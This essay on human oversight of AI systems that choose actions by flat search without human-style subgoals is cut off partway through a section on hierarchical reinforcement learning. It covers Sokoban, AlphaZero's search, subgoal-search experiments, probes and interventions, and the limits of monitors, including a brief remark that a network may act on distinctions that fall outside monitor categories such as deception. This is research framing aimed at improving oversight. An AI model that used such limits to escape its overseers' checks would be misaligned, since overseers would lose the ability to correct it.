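# Overseeing AI systems that do not break problems into human subgoals

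## What it means to oversee a system that does not think in human steps

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene to reduce risk. They judge oversight effective if harms become rarer and less severe. They say that intervening requires both the power to change what the system does and enough understanding to recognise that it needs changing.

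Understanding is the hard part of overseeing a system that is better at its task than the people in charge of it. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) emphasize people's limited attention for keeping the training of AI models on course. Bowman and colleagues (2022) focus on the possibility that the system outperforms its supervisors at most of the skills the task requires.

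The problem is especially acute with one kind of capable system, which chooses actions by searching over single moves, guided by a learned estimate of how good each resulting position is. Its design does not require the intermediate goals that a person would set. A box-pushing puzzle is enough to illustrate this.

### A level with a blocked corridor

Sokoban, a Japanese computer puzzle from the early 1980s, is played on a grid of walls and floor squares. Some floor squares hold boxes, and an equal number are targets. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once. The level is solved when every box is on a target.

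In Sokoban, the player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and unless that corner is a target, the level is lost. *PACE* (2026), a paper on long-horizon reasoning in AI, contrasts Sokoban with sliding-tile puzzles, where a player can undo any mistake.

In the small level below, # is a wall, P is the player, A and B are boxes, and the two dots are targets.

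```
###########
#   ###   #
#PB  A  ..#
#   ###   #
###########
```

In a box-pushing puzzle, two rooms are joined by a corridor one square wide. The player must push boxes A and B onto targets, and A is sitting in the corridor. After looking for a few seconds, a person says "first clear the corridor", meaning that they would walk round B, push A to the far target in four pushes, then come back and push B to its target in six. Clearing the corridor is a *subgoal*, an intermediate state or condition that a planner aims for on the way to the final goal.

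It is also good advice, because four of the five possible first pushes lose the level. Pushing B to the right loses because it blocks the doorway. With A still in the corridor, B has nowhere useful to go, and the player can no longer reach A. The push is tempting because it moves a box towards the targets.

People seem to rely heavily on breaking problems into subgoals. Jarušek and Pelánek recorded almost three hundred people playing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban online. *Difficulty Rating of Sokoban Puzzle* (2010) describes humans as poor at systematic search and good at breaking problems up. It compares two levels with four boxes each. Players took a median of about three minutes to solve the level that splits easily into two subproblems, and almost 54 minutes to solve the one that hardly splits at all. *Human Problem Solving* (2010), their longer report on the same data, suggests that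 bottlenecks, the narrow points in the space of possible positions, could serve as hints for a stuck player because they divide the problem naturally.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) propose in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* that people pick subgoals to reduce the computation that planning takes. In their model, a plan for reaching a subgoal loses a point for every step it contains and loses more for the time spent computing it. A good set of subgoals keeps the total loss low across all the tasks a person may face in an environment. If this is roughly right, human subgoals reflect the demands of human planning, and there is no particular reason to expect a machine with different demands to settle on the same subgoals, or on any.

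### How a program solves the same level

*Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Gomes and Selman, 2020) describes a Sokoban program that does not break problems into human subgoals. Its core is a neural network that takes the board as input and produces two outputs.

One output is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. On the level above, a well-trained policy would put most of its probability on pushing A to the right and very little on the other four pushes. The other output is a *value function*, a learned estimate of the eventual outcome from a situation. In this program it estimates the number of pushes left, so lower is better. The estimate is about ten at the start, nine after A's first push, and the maximum for a position where B has plugged the doorway.

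*Search* means trying out sequences of pushes in simulation before making one for real. The policy guides the trials towards promising pushes, and the value function scores the positions they lead to. The program then uses the results to choose a real push. Feng and colleagues ran 1,600 trials for each choice, using a method modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. *Flat search* is search over single actions, guided by a policy and a value function, with no intermediate goals. Some writers call it "monolithic search".

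Nothing in this procedure corresponds to "clear the corridor". The program pushes A because trials that begin with A lead to positions with low estimates, and trials that begin with B do not. Feng and colleagues did break the training into steps, starting with easier versions of each level that had two boxes and gradually adding more. But a two-box version is a separate puzzle, and solving it is not a stage in solving the full level.

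Other Sokoban programs do have subgoals. *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2021) describes one in which a generator proposes intermediate boards and a lower-level policy finds the moves to reach them. TheoryCoder, the program in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025), plans with an abstract step called "push_to_hole", which stores one box at a time. An overseer can print and read the subgoals of either program, but with flat search can print only the pushes and the numbers attached to them.

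The remaining option is to examine the network itself. When it processes a board, each layer computes an array of numbers, called its *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. The activations for the level above will differ from those for the same level with an empty corridor, and that difference may contain something like the concept of a blocked corridor.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's activations. Researchers collect activations from many boards, label each board "blocked" or "clear", and train the probe to predict the label from the activations alone. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. They also train comparison probes on the raw board. This precaution is important because, if the comparison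 probes do equally well, the original probes may be computing the concept themselves instead of detecting it in the network.

An *intervention* changes the activations to test whether they cause the behaviour. If researchers write "clear" into the network's activations while A is still in the corridor, and the program now pushes B, then the network was using that information to choose, not just storing it. Any large disturbance might change the choice of push, so Bush and colleagues make random changes of similar size as a control.

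### No subgoals, no structure, no readable structure

People can easily confuse at least three different claims when they reason from "this program has no subgoals" to "there is nothing in this program that a person could follow". These claims need different evidence.

The mildest claim one can make in saying that a system does not think in human steps is that its algorithm contains no explicit subgoals. We can check this by reading the code, and it is true of Feng and colleagues' program.

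A much stronger claim is that the trained network has no internal structure, meaning that nothing in it corresponds to intermediate conditions, plans or regularities of the puzzle. The code is almost no help in testing this claim, because the programmers wrote the training procedure and the training procedure set the weights. A network that gives a bad score to every board with a plugged doorway is responding to doorways in some sense. It might do so through a single internal feature reused on every board, or through a thousand local patterns that happen to agree. The same code could produce either, and only experiments on the trained network can distinguish them.

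Then there is the claim that the network has structure which people cannot read. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, separate identifying an internal representation from interpreting it. Researchers might locate a pattern, measure when it is active and show by intervention that it drives behaviour, and still have no human concept for what it tracks. In Sokoban this would be a pattern that lights up on certain boards and whose removal reliably ruins the program's play, though no player can say what the boards have in common. (They write about language models, but say that the problem applies to learned neural representations more generally.)

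Evidence for the first of these claims is not evidence for either of the others. Evidence from probes also supports narrower conclusions than it may seem to. A probe tests only for the concept its labels describe, so when it fails, the network may still represent much else. Successful probes are limited evidence too. Pierucci and colleagues point out that most methods for studying networks start from a concept people already have, so the familiar concepts in the literature partly reflect where researchers have looked.

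Researchers disagree about how much unreadable structure to expect. Pierucci and colleagues argue that a network with N possible internal states allows 2^N ways of sorting those states into two groups, far more than anyone could usefully describe. They accept that this leaves room for unreadable distinctions without showing that trained networks use any, since nearly all of the groupings are arbitrary. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) conjectures that networks have few or no "alien concepts" that are vital to their behaviour, meaning machine concepts that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. It identifies this as the assumption on which the study of network internals rests.

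Saying that people "cannot" understand an AI system can mean two things. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, because they have too many weights for anyone to go through, from systems that are opaque in principle, because no user or developer is in a position to understand them. Better tools could remove the first kind of opacity. A part of a network that nobody has yet interpreted could be opaque in either sense.

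The essay *Search versus design* shows how natural the slide is. By "search" it means the trial and error of training that finds a network, not the finished program's search over pushes. It argues that human designers build things out of parts with simple, accurate descriptions, while training does not need such descriptions. Comprehensible networks are a tiny fraction of all possible networks, so a process that does not aim for them will almost certainly find an incomprehensible one.

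This argument infers what is inside a network from how the network was produced. Its weak point is the counting, because training does not draw networks at random. Training favours networks that score positions well, including rare ones, and a single reusable feature for blocked corridors may do that using less of the network's capacity than a thousand separate patterns. The argument makes unreadable networks plausible, but it can't replace inspecting one.

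### What the overseer wants to know

How much any of this matters depends on what the overseer is after.

Sometimes the overseer only wants to know whether an answer is right. For the level above, the overseer can check this easily by replaying the ten pushes and seeing whether both boxes end up on targets, without thinking about corridors. If the program instead reports that some other level has no solution, there is nothing to replay, and the overseer must either repeat the search or obtain an argument that no solution exists. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with tasks of this harder kind, which are too complex for people to verify directly.

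An overseer may also want to predict what the system will do next. One correct solution is little evidence of whether it will still cope if someone adds a third box or moves the targets into the left-hand room. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025), a literature review, describes people as understanding a system when they can predict its behaviour. From here on, a system is *legible* if a competent person can understand a description of it and use that description to predict what it will do. An overseer can instead run the program on a new board and watch, but only if somebody has thought of that board and a bad outcome would do no damage.

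Ruling out harmful aims is even harder. In the level above, both targets are at the right-hand end of the middle row. A program that had learned to push boxes as far right as possible could solve it with the same ten pushes as a program that had learned to put boxes on targets. Their solutions could also match on a thousand levels built like this one, so an overseer could correctly predict every push and still not know which program was running.

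The difference is harmless in a puzzle, but it could be what matters most in a system that acts in the world. Ruling it out requires evidence about situations that have not come up yet. Pierucci and colleagues also worry that monitors rely on categories people can specify, such as deception or power seeking, while a network may act on distinctions that fall outside all of them.

Whether unreadable structure is a problem depends on what an overseer is trying to do. It does not prevent an overseer from replaying ten pushes. It makes the system's behaviour harder to predict, though long experience of that behaviour can partly make up for this. It matters most when an overseer is trying to work out the system's aim, because several aims may fit the same behaviour.

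Researchers have tried several ways to oversee systems that do not think in human steps. One is a *decomposition scheme*, which divides a task, or an argument about its answer, into parts that a person can judge. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, is an example. Another is to read the network's internals, using probes and interventions to find out what it represents and whether its behaviour depends on those representations. A third is to check only the results, without examining the process that produced them.

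## How search with a learned value function works, and when subgoals would help it

AlphaZero is the best-known program that uses flat search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, shogi and Go, each by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Within 24 hours it was beating a world-champion program in each game, and it lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish. Its successor, MuZero, also has to learn how moves change the position.

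Stockfish scored positions using hand-written features, including pawn structure and king safety, so part of its evaluation was already in human terms. AlphaZero scores positions with a neural network instead. In Go there was little choice, because nobody had found hand-written rules that worked well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value v. The probabilities are *priors*, the policy's guesses before any search. The value is the expected result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. (The Sokoban program's value function counted the pushes left, so lower was better. Here higher is better.)

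The search builds a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before every move. A simulation starts at the root and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it. In the *backup* step, the program then adds that value to a running average for each move on the path back to the root. The sign of the value flips at every level, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

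At each position on the way down, the program has to decide which move to follow. Silver and colleagues describe the rule in words: it favours moves with few visits, a high prior and a high average value. The usual formula gives each move the score

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

and follows the move with the highest score. Q is the move's running average, P is its prior, n is the number of simulations that have already followed it, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves that the policy likes and the search has neglected, and it shrinks as a move collects visits.

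Suppose c is 1.5 and there are three moves, with 15 visits between them:

| Move | Prior P | Average value Q | Visits n | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The search follows the third move next, although the policy gave it the lowest probability. Its results so far are good, but they come from only one visit. Suppose this simulation ends in a position worth −0.20 to the player choosing the move. The third move's average drops from 0.40 to 0.10 and its score to 0.30. The second move now has the highest score, 0.61, so the next simulation goes there.

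The search visits a move more often if the move keeps looking good as the search goes deeper, and the program uses these visit counts to choose its real move. In matches it plays the most visited move, so if the search above stopped with 10, 4 and 2 visits, it would play the first. In training games it picks a move at random, with probability proportional to the move's visits.

Like the Sokoban program, this search uses no subgoals. The score depends on priors, averages and counts, each of which belongs to a single move in a single position.

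### How the search trains the network

The search usually finds better moves than the policy's first guess, so AlphaZero trains the policy to imitate the search. It trains the value function on how the games turned out. For each position the training reduces the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1), π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move a, and p(a) is the network's prior for that move. The last term penalises large weights θ, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

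In the example, the visit shares are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and the priors were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The middle part of the loss is about 0.908. Its minimum is about 0.900, when the priors match the visit shares, so training would adjust the policy only slightly. If the network had valued the position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first part would be 0.8², or 0.64, and training would push the value up.

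The updated network then guides the search in the next games, which provide the next training targets. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess this way. Leela Chess Zero, a current chess engine, uses the same loop. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) note in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that its policy network plays strongly even without a search. This makes sense, since the policy was trained to predict the results of a search.

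Training does not use subgoals either. The network is trained to predict visit shares and final results, and it gets no credit for reaching a useful intermediate position unless the game goes well afterwards.

### What a reader can learn from the search tree

An overseer can print the whole tree, which is an unusually accurate record of why the program chose its move, because the counts in it determined that choice. A person's explanation of a chess move may be something they came up with later. The tree shows which moves the program considered, which replies it predicted, and where its estimate of a move's value changed. In the example, a reader could see that the third move looked promising until one particular continuation turned out badly.

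A reader can't tell from the tree why that continuation was bad. Each branch ends in a number from the network. If the game finishes within the tree, the rules explain the number, but otherwise nothing in the tree does.

In the Sokoban level with the blocked corridor, a reader might notice that all the promising branches start by pushing box A to the right, and conclude that the program is clearing the corridor. They could test this reasonable guess by removing A and checking whether the value of pushing B improves. But "clear the corridor" is the reader's summary of the branches. The program may have no equivalent subgoal, and it may behave differently on another board than the summary predicts.

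The tree also gets less informative as the network gets better, since more of the judgement is then in the network. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to the most promising lines.

### Why a flat policy can be optimal

In principle, a program need not lose anything by working without subgoals if it has access to the full *state*, meaning everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next.

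To see why, suppose a perfect player uses subgoals. A table listing the move this player makes in every position is a flat policy, and it plays just as well. The player might make different moves in the same position, depending on the current subgoal. But if the position determines what can happen next, one of those moves is at least as good as the other, and the table can keep that one. Someone halfway through pushing A along the corridor doesn't need to remember that they are clearing the corridor, because they can see where A is.

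A chessboard alone does not meet the full-state condition, because the rules on castling and repetition depend on earlier moves. Silver and colleagues therefore included castling rights, a count of repetitions and the last eight positions in the network's input. The problem is harder for a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings. In a corridor, it may need a record of whether it has already searched the room at the end, and a stored subgoal is one way to keep that record.

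So in a fully observed puzzle, subgoals are never necessary for choosing the best move. However, the argument only shows that an optimal flat policy exists. A table listing the best move for every chess position would be far too large to write down, and finding good moves without one takes computation. If subgoals help in these puzzles, it must be because they make good moves easier to find or learn.

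### What a subgoal saves

Suppose a puzzle has 4 possible moves in every position and its solution is 20 moves long. A search that tries every move reaches 4²⁰ final positions, or about 1.1 trillion.

Now suppose someone tells the program which position it should reach after 10 moves. It can search for a route to that midpoint and then for a route from there to the goal. Each search has 4¹⁰ final positions, so the total is about 2.1 million, which is more than 500,000 times smaller than the total for a single 20-move search.

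With an exact value function, the program doesn't need a tree. At each of 20 steps, it evaluates the 4 positions it can reach in one move and goes to the best one, for a total of 80 evaluations.

| What the program knows | Positions to examine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.1 trillion |
| The midpoint | about 2.1 million |
| Three evenly spaced subgoals | 4,096 |
| Every position on the route | 80 |
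| An exact value function | 80 |
| An exact value function and the midpoint | 80 |

The last three rows matter most. Once the program has an exact value function, adding the midpoint saves nothing, because the value function already does the job of a subgoal at every step.

Real programs are between the top and the bottom of this table. If a policy could reliably rule out two of the four moves, the full search would have 2²⁰ final positions, or about a million, and a midpoint would reduce that to 2,048. That is still a large saving, but the program can probably search a million positions without a midpoint, though it could not search a trillion.

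The table also overstates the benefit of subgoals, because it assumes the program is given a correct midpoint without having to search for it. A program that has to find its own midpoint may try many that don't lead to a solution. In this puzzle, it could try about half a million before losing its advantage over an exhaustive search, but hardly any before losing its advantage over a search that uses a good value function.

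### How people choose subgoals

People don't have anything close to an exact value function for most of the problems they face, and they can consider only a few possibilities. Correa and colleagues explain human subgoals by weighing the quality of a solution against the effort of planning it. In their example, someone walking from work to an unfamiliar post office may plan a route through a café they know. This route may not be the shortest, but it takes less thought to plan.

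Their model has three levels, each inside the next. At the lowest level, a search algorithm plans a route from a state s to a subgoal z, and the model scores the result:

R(s, z) = the average of −(length of the route) − (time spent searching)

The middle level chains subgoals together. The value of being at s is

V(s) = the maximum over z of R(s, z) + V(z)

where z can be any available subgoal or the final goal itself. The top level chooses the set of subgoals, and the best set is the one with the highest average V over all the journeys the person may have to make.

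For example, suppose the direct route to the post office is 10 steps long and takes 100 units of thought to find, so it scores −110. A route through the café is 12 steps long and takes 45 units of thought, so it scores −57, and the model would choose it. If the person had a map that reduced the thinking to 5 units for either route, the direct route would score higher, at −15 compared with −17.

The best subgoals therefore depend on how the planner searches. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, shows this on a small grid. Breadth-first search, which explores outwards in every direction, visited 49 squares without a subgoal and 26 with the best one. A search that also used an estimate of the distance to the goal visited 28 squares without a subgoal and 13 with one. The subgoal saved 23 squares in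 the first search and 15 in the second. As a proportion, the saving was slightly larger in the second, so subgoals can still help when the planner has a rough distance estimate. In the later paper, a subgoal made a random walk slower, because a random walker may reach the goal by chance without passing through the subgoal.

The best subgoals can also depend on the search algorithm. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, breadth-first search did best with one bottleneck position and two of its neighbours as subgoals, while a search that used a distance estimate did best with three bottlenecks spread across the puzzle.

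Most theories predict that people put their subgoals at bottlenecks. In experiments by Solway and colleagues that the 2020 paper reanalyses, people planning a route tended to name the bottleneck first. They were also quicker to confirm that a location was on the best route if it was a bottleneck. The model explains both results, but not a third, in which people overwhelmingly placed a bus stop at a bottleneck. Under the model, no subgoal on that map was worth having. Correa and colleagues suggest that choosing a bus stop may be a different task from planning.

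Obvious bottlenecks are a poor test because most theories make the same predictions about them. For the later study, Correa and colleagues therefore chose 30 maps at random from a collection of 11,117 eight-location maps. Of the 952 people who completed the experiment, 806 navigated well enough to meet inclusion rules set in advance. Each person made 60 journeys on one map, half of them to a neighbouring location, and could see only the connections from their current location. They then answered questions about which locations they would use as subgoals.

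Among the theories that derive subgoals from a purpose they serve, the one based on how much computation search takes predicted the answers best. A simpler rule predicted them even better. It picks locations by *betweenness centrality*, which is how often a location lies on the shortest routes between other locations. Its choices mostly match those of the search-based theory, and people may be using something like it as a shortcut.

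The study is good evidence about which subgoals people choose when asked for one, but only modest evidence about how much they rely on them. When several routes were equally short, participants had taken one through the subgoal they later named 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected by chance. The instructions had also told them that setting subgoals might help.

### When subgoal search beats flat search

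In *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024), Zawalski, Góral and colleagues tested whether subgoals help machines in the same way. They used Sokoban, the Rubik's Cube, sliding-tile puzzles and a benchmark of proofs of inequalities. They compared two programs that searched over subgoals proposed by a generator with three flat programs that searched over single moves.

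This comparison is fairer than earlier ones for two reasons. The programs all used the same value function, so none evaluated positions more accurately than the others. Every state a program visited also counted toward its search budget, including states on the way to a subgoal. Some earlier studies counted only the subgoals, which understated how much computation subgoal search used.

Subgoal search was much less sensitive than flat search to errors in the value function. Zawalski and colleagues added random noise to the value estimates and increased it until the estimates were meaningless. The best flat program went from solving nearly every puzzle to solving almost none, while the adaptive subgoal program, which varies how far ahead it aims, hardly got worse.

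A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a program chooses among three options using noisy estimates of the distance to the goal. If each option is one move away, the true distances differ by at most two, which is far less than an error of 20. If each option is up to eight moves away, the differences are larger and the noise is less likely to hide them. In their model, with errors of up to 20, single moves gain 0.025 steps of progress per action and eight-move subgoals gain 0.175. With perfect estimates, both gain half a step per action.

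However, this doesn't fully explain the result. The adaptive program generates one subgoal at a time and barely uses the value function unless it gets stuck. Noisy values do little harm mainly because the program relies instead on a generator trained on solved puzzles. Zawalski and colleagues point out that a flat program could do something similar by following its policy until it got stuck, but they did not test one.

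Mixed training data produced a more natural kind of error. The Rubik's Cube data combined solutions from four methods, including a beginner's method that takes 150 to 200 moves and an optimising solver that takes 20 to 40. A value function trained on both gave inconsistent estimates of how far a scrambled cube was from being solved, ranging from 14 to 90 moves when most cubes need 20 to 26. Along a beginner's solution, the estimated distance rose for about 30 moves before falling. Flat search usually abandoned such a path, whereas a subgoal program could cross the rising stretch in five jumps.

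The subgoal programs' lead disappeared when the data came from a single solver. The best flat program matched the best subgoal program even when both had learned only from the beginner's method, which produces very long solutions. This is evidence against the common belief that subgoals help simply because a problem is long. Length may instead matter because it causes errors in the value function.

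Subgoal search also did better when many moves were similar. In one test, researchers gave the Rubik's Cube programs 100 copies of every move. Flat search often filled its shortlist with copies of the same move, and its success rate fell below 35%. The subgoal programs were almost unaffected because they propose positions rather than moves. The inequality benchmark has many similar actions even without added copies, with up to a million valid actions at a step, and subgoal search was clearly better there.

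In Sokoban, subgoal programs reached fewer dead ends. About 22% of the states visited by the flat program most like AlphaZero's search were already lost, compared with about 9% for the adaptive subgoal program. But all the value functions were trained only on successful solutions, so their training data contained no lost positions. AlphaZero's value function is trained on defeats as well as victories and should be better at recognising lost positions. The experiment therefore shows that subgoals can compensate for a value function's lack of training on lost positions, but not that an AlphaZero-style program would have the same gap.

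### Later comparisons

Two later studies let the programs learn from their own attempts, and they point in opposite directions.

*Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (Tuero, Buro and Lelis, 2025) compared a search method with and without learned subgoals. Both versions started with untrained networks and had to solve puzzles to get training data. On hard problems, the version without subgoals got almost no training data. In 16 hours it solved 54 of 10,000 training problems in a crafting game, 19 in a game about collecting diamonds and none in a routing puzzle. The version with subgoals solved 9,985, 10,000 and 10,000.

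Part of the difference is that the subgoal version could also learn from failed searches, which the flat version discarded. The subgoal version found clusters of connected positions in the failed search trees and practised getting from one cluster to the next. But in a test on the diamond game, subgoals still helped a lot when the program learned only from successful searches.

The subgoals also had to be combined with a value function. A version with subgoals but no estimate of the remaining distance solved only 9 of the hard crafting problems and 31 of the hard diamond problems. On easier versions of the games, where flat search could complete its training, the final programs with and without subgoals were about equally good. In the diamond game, the two needed an average of about 54 and 53 search steps to solve a test problem. So the largest benefit of subgoals came early in training,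 before the flat program had a useful policy or value function.

The following year, some of the same researchers beat their own subgoal method without using explicit subgoals. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, describe a search that can start afresh from any position it has already reached. It divides its effort among these starting points. In one version, each position gets the weight

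w = exp(−α · h / h₀)

where h is the learned estimate of the distance to the goal, h₀ is the same estimate for the initial position, and α controls how strongly the search favours promising positions. If α is 10, a position that seems half as far from the goal as the start gets about 55 times the weight of one that seems nine-tenths as far.

The researchers made the diamond game harder by covering more of the board with dirt, which disappears when the player walks through it and is irrelevant to the task. At 10% dirt, both methods solved essentially all of the 10,000 training problems. At 30%, the subgoal method solved 11 and the new method solved 9,996. The new method still solved 9,995 when half the board was dirt. The subgoal method has to generate pictures of future boards, and according to Tuero and colleagues, it wasted capacity on drawing the dirt.

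This is the clearest case so far of a learned estimate replacing explicit subgoals, though the search still divides the problem in a sense, because each promising position becomes the start of a smaller search. On Sokoban test problems, the new method needed more search steps than the subgoal method, about 2,600 against 1,600. In the three games with dead ends, relying on the distance estimate alone made training less stable, and combining it with information about clusters of positions was more reliable.

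### What this predicts as value functions improve

These results fit the example about search effort fairly well. Subgoals help most when the value function is noisy, inconsistent or barely trained, and a good value function makes them much less useful. If value functions keep improving, capable systems should need explicit subgoals less and less. The exceptions will probably be problems where good estimates are hard to learn, such as those with many hidden dead ends or so little early success that training can't begin.

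Overseers who want to divide a task into parts that people can check may therefore find that a system has no suitable parts. They can train it to work in steps, or ask for an argument once it has an answer, but its own search requires neither. Either approach may also reduce performance, as generating boards did in the dirt experiment.

A system with explicit subgoals would not necessarily solve the problem either. The subgoals in these experiments were positions a certain number of steps ahead, or positions in a neighbouring cluster. An overseer can print such a board, but nothing in the training requires it to mean anything to a person. Unlike a useful subgoal such as "clear the corridor", a picture of the board eight moves later doesn't explain what matters about the board or apply to other levels.

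As value functions improve, overseers who want to read the system's internals need to study the network more and the search tree less. In the extreme case of 80 evaluations, the tree is just a list of positions and scores, and the useful information is in how the network produced the scores.

The search-cost argument concerns the number of positions a search has to examine, so it can't be used to predict what the value function represents. A network also has limited capacity, which may favour a reusable feature for blocked corridors. A system could therefore have no use for subgoals in its search and still represent something like them in its value function.

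## What hierarchical reinforcement learning finds when it chooses its own subgoals

In the subgoal search programs described so far, the designers decided what would count as a subgoal, such as the board position eight moves ahead. Hierarchical reinforcement learning can leave more of that decision to the system. The system learns by trial and error from rewards, with a higher level that picks subgoals or sub-policies and a lower level that carries them out. If such systems reliably discovered stages like "clear the corridor", an overseer could read those stages directly.

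### Options and goal-conditioned hierarchies

The most widely used formal version of a stage is the *option*. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, define an option as a triple (I, π, β):

- I is the start set, the states in which the option may begin.
- π is a sub-policy, which gives each action a probability while the option is running.
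- β is a termination rule, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state.

For a robot in a building, "leave this room" could be an option. Its start set is every position in the room, its sub-policy heads for the door, and β is 1 in the doorway and 0 everywhere else. A higher-level policy picks an option, the option runs until its termination rule stops it, and the higher-level policy picks again. A single action also counts as an option that always stops after one step.

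A *goal-conditioned hierarchy* has no list of options. The higher level outputs a goal, and a single lower-level policy takes both the state and the goal as input. In HIRO, an algorithm from 2018, the goal g is a desired change in the state s, and the lower level's reward for reaching state s′ is

−‖s + g − s′‖

which is minus the distance by which it missed. If a robot at (2, 3) has the goal (4, 0) and gets to (5, 3), it is one unit short and its reward is −1. The higher level learns from the reward for the task itself.

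### How option-critic learns options from reward

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) showed how to learn options, which are sub-policies with their own termination rules, from the task's reward alone. The designer chooses the number of options but supplies no subgoals. Every option can start in any state.

When the agent arrives in a state s with option o running, it can continue or let the higher-level policy choose again. Let Q(s, o) be the expected reward from continuing and V(s) the expected reward from choosing again. The value of arriving is then

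U(o, s) = (1 − β) · Q(s, o) + β · V(s)

Training changes β in whichever direction raises U. Suppose continuing is worth 0.8 and choosing again is worth 0.9. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 then raises U from 0.81 to 0.85, so training makes the option more likely to stop here. If continuing were worth 0.95, training would make the option less likely to stop. The sub-policies learn in a similar way, and an action gets credit for everything that follows it, including what happens after the option ends.

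Bacon and colleagues tested the option-critic agent in Four Rooms, a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways. Whether it had four options or eight, it learned to make them most likely to end near the doorways, where a person might also put subgoals. After 1,000 episodes the researchers moved the goal, and the option-critic agent recovered faster than two agents that didn't use options. Klissarov and colleagues take the doorway result as a sign that readable structure emerges naturally when options are learned from the task's reward.

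### Two ways for options to collapse

Options learned this way tend to shrink until each lasts a single step. The higher level then makes a new choice at every step, so the system acts as a flat policy with extra components. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) gives the basic reason: single actions are enough to solve any fully observed problem optimally, so the reward provides no lasting incentive to keep options long.

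Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, point to a more mechanical cause. In the version they study, V is the value of the best available option. If three options are worth 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, choosing again is worth 0.9, so continuing the first is worth 0.2 less, continuing the second is worth 0.1 less, and continuing the third is worth the same. Continuing is never worth more than choosing again, so training can push β up but not down.

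Options can also collapse in the opposite direction, with the same option running throughout every episode. That option is then a flat policy too.

The usual remedy is a *deliberation cost*, a penalty for ending an option, which *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) applies to option-critic. With a penalty of 0.15, the option worth 0.8 above would continue, because switching gains only 0.1, but the option worth 0.7 would still end. The designer sets the penalty and so partly determines how long a stage lasts.

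Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, note that an agent still switches options too often if the penalty for switching is too small, and can't adapt if it is too large. They replace the fixed penalty with the gap in value between the current option and its best alternative. When the goal moved in a task called Pinball, their agent succeeded in 52% of its first ten episodes, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed penalty. They also show that an agent can't learn the penalty by maximising reward, because the best penalty would then be zero.

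*The Termination Critic* (2019) uses predictability instead of reward to decide where options end, which kept the options from all collapsing onto the same policy. These remedies can produce longer or more distinct options, but only by adding a preference that is not in the task's reward. If an overseer finds long, distinct stages in such a system, that added preference may be partly responsible.

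### Why hierarchy helped simulated robots

Hierarchical systems have sometimes done far better than flat ones. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied four such cases in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* A simulated four-legged robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor (AntMaze), push an obstacle aside to reach a target (AntPush), push a small block to a target (AntBlock), or push a small block to a target in a maze (AntBlockMaze). Flat agents made almost no progress in 10 million training steps.

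The researchers tested four explanations. High-level actions last longer than single actions and are more meaningful, since "go two metres east" is closer to the task than a force on a joint. Either property could make it easier for the robot to learn from experience or help it collect better experience (*exploration*).

| Proposed benefit of hierarchy | What Nachum and colleagues concluded |
|---|---|
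| Longer actions make learning easier | Only by allowing multi-step rewards, which flat agents can also use |
| Longer actions improve exploration | Yes, and they help flat agents too |
| Meaningful actions make learning easier | No |
| Meaningful actions improve exploration | Yes, and they help flat agents too |

(An agent uses *multi-step rewards* if it adds up the actual rewards over several steps before relying on an estimate of what comes next.)

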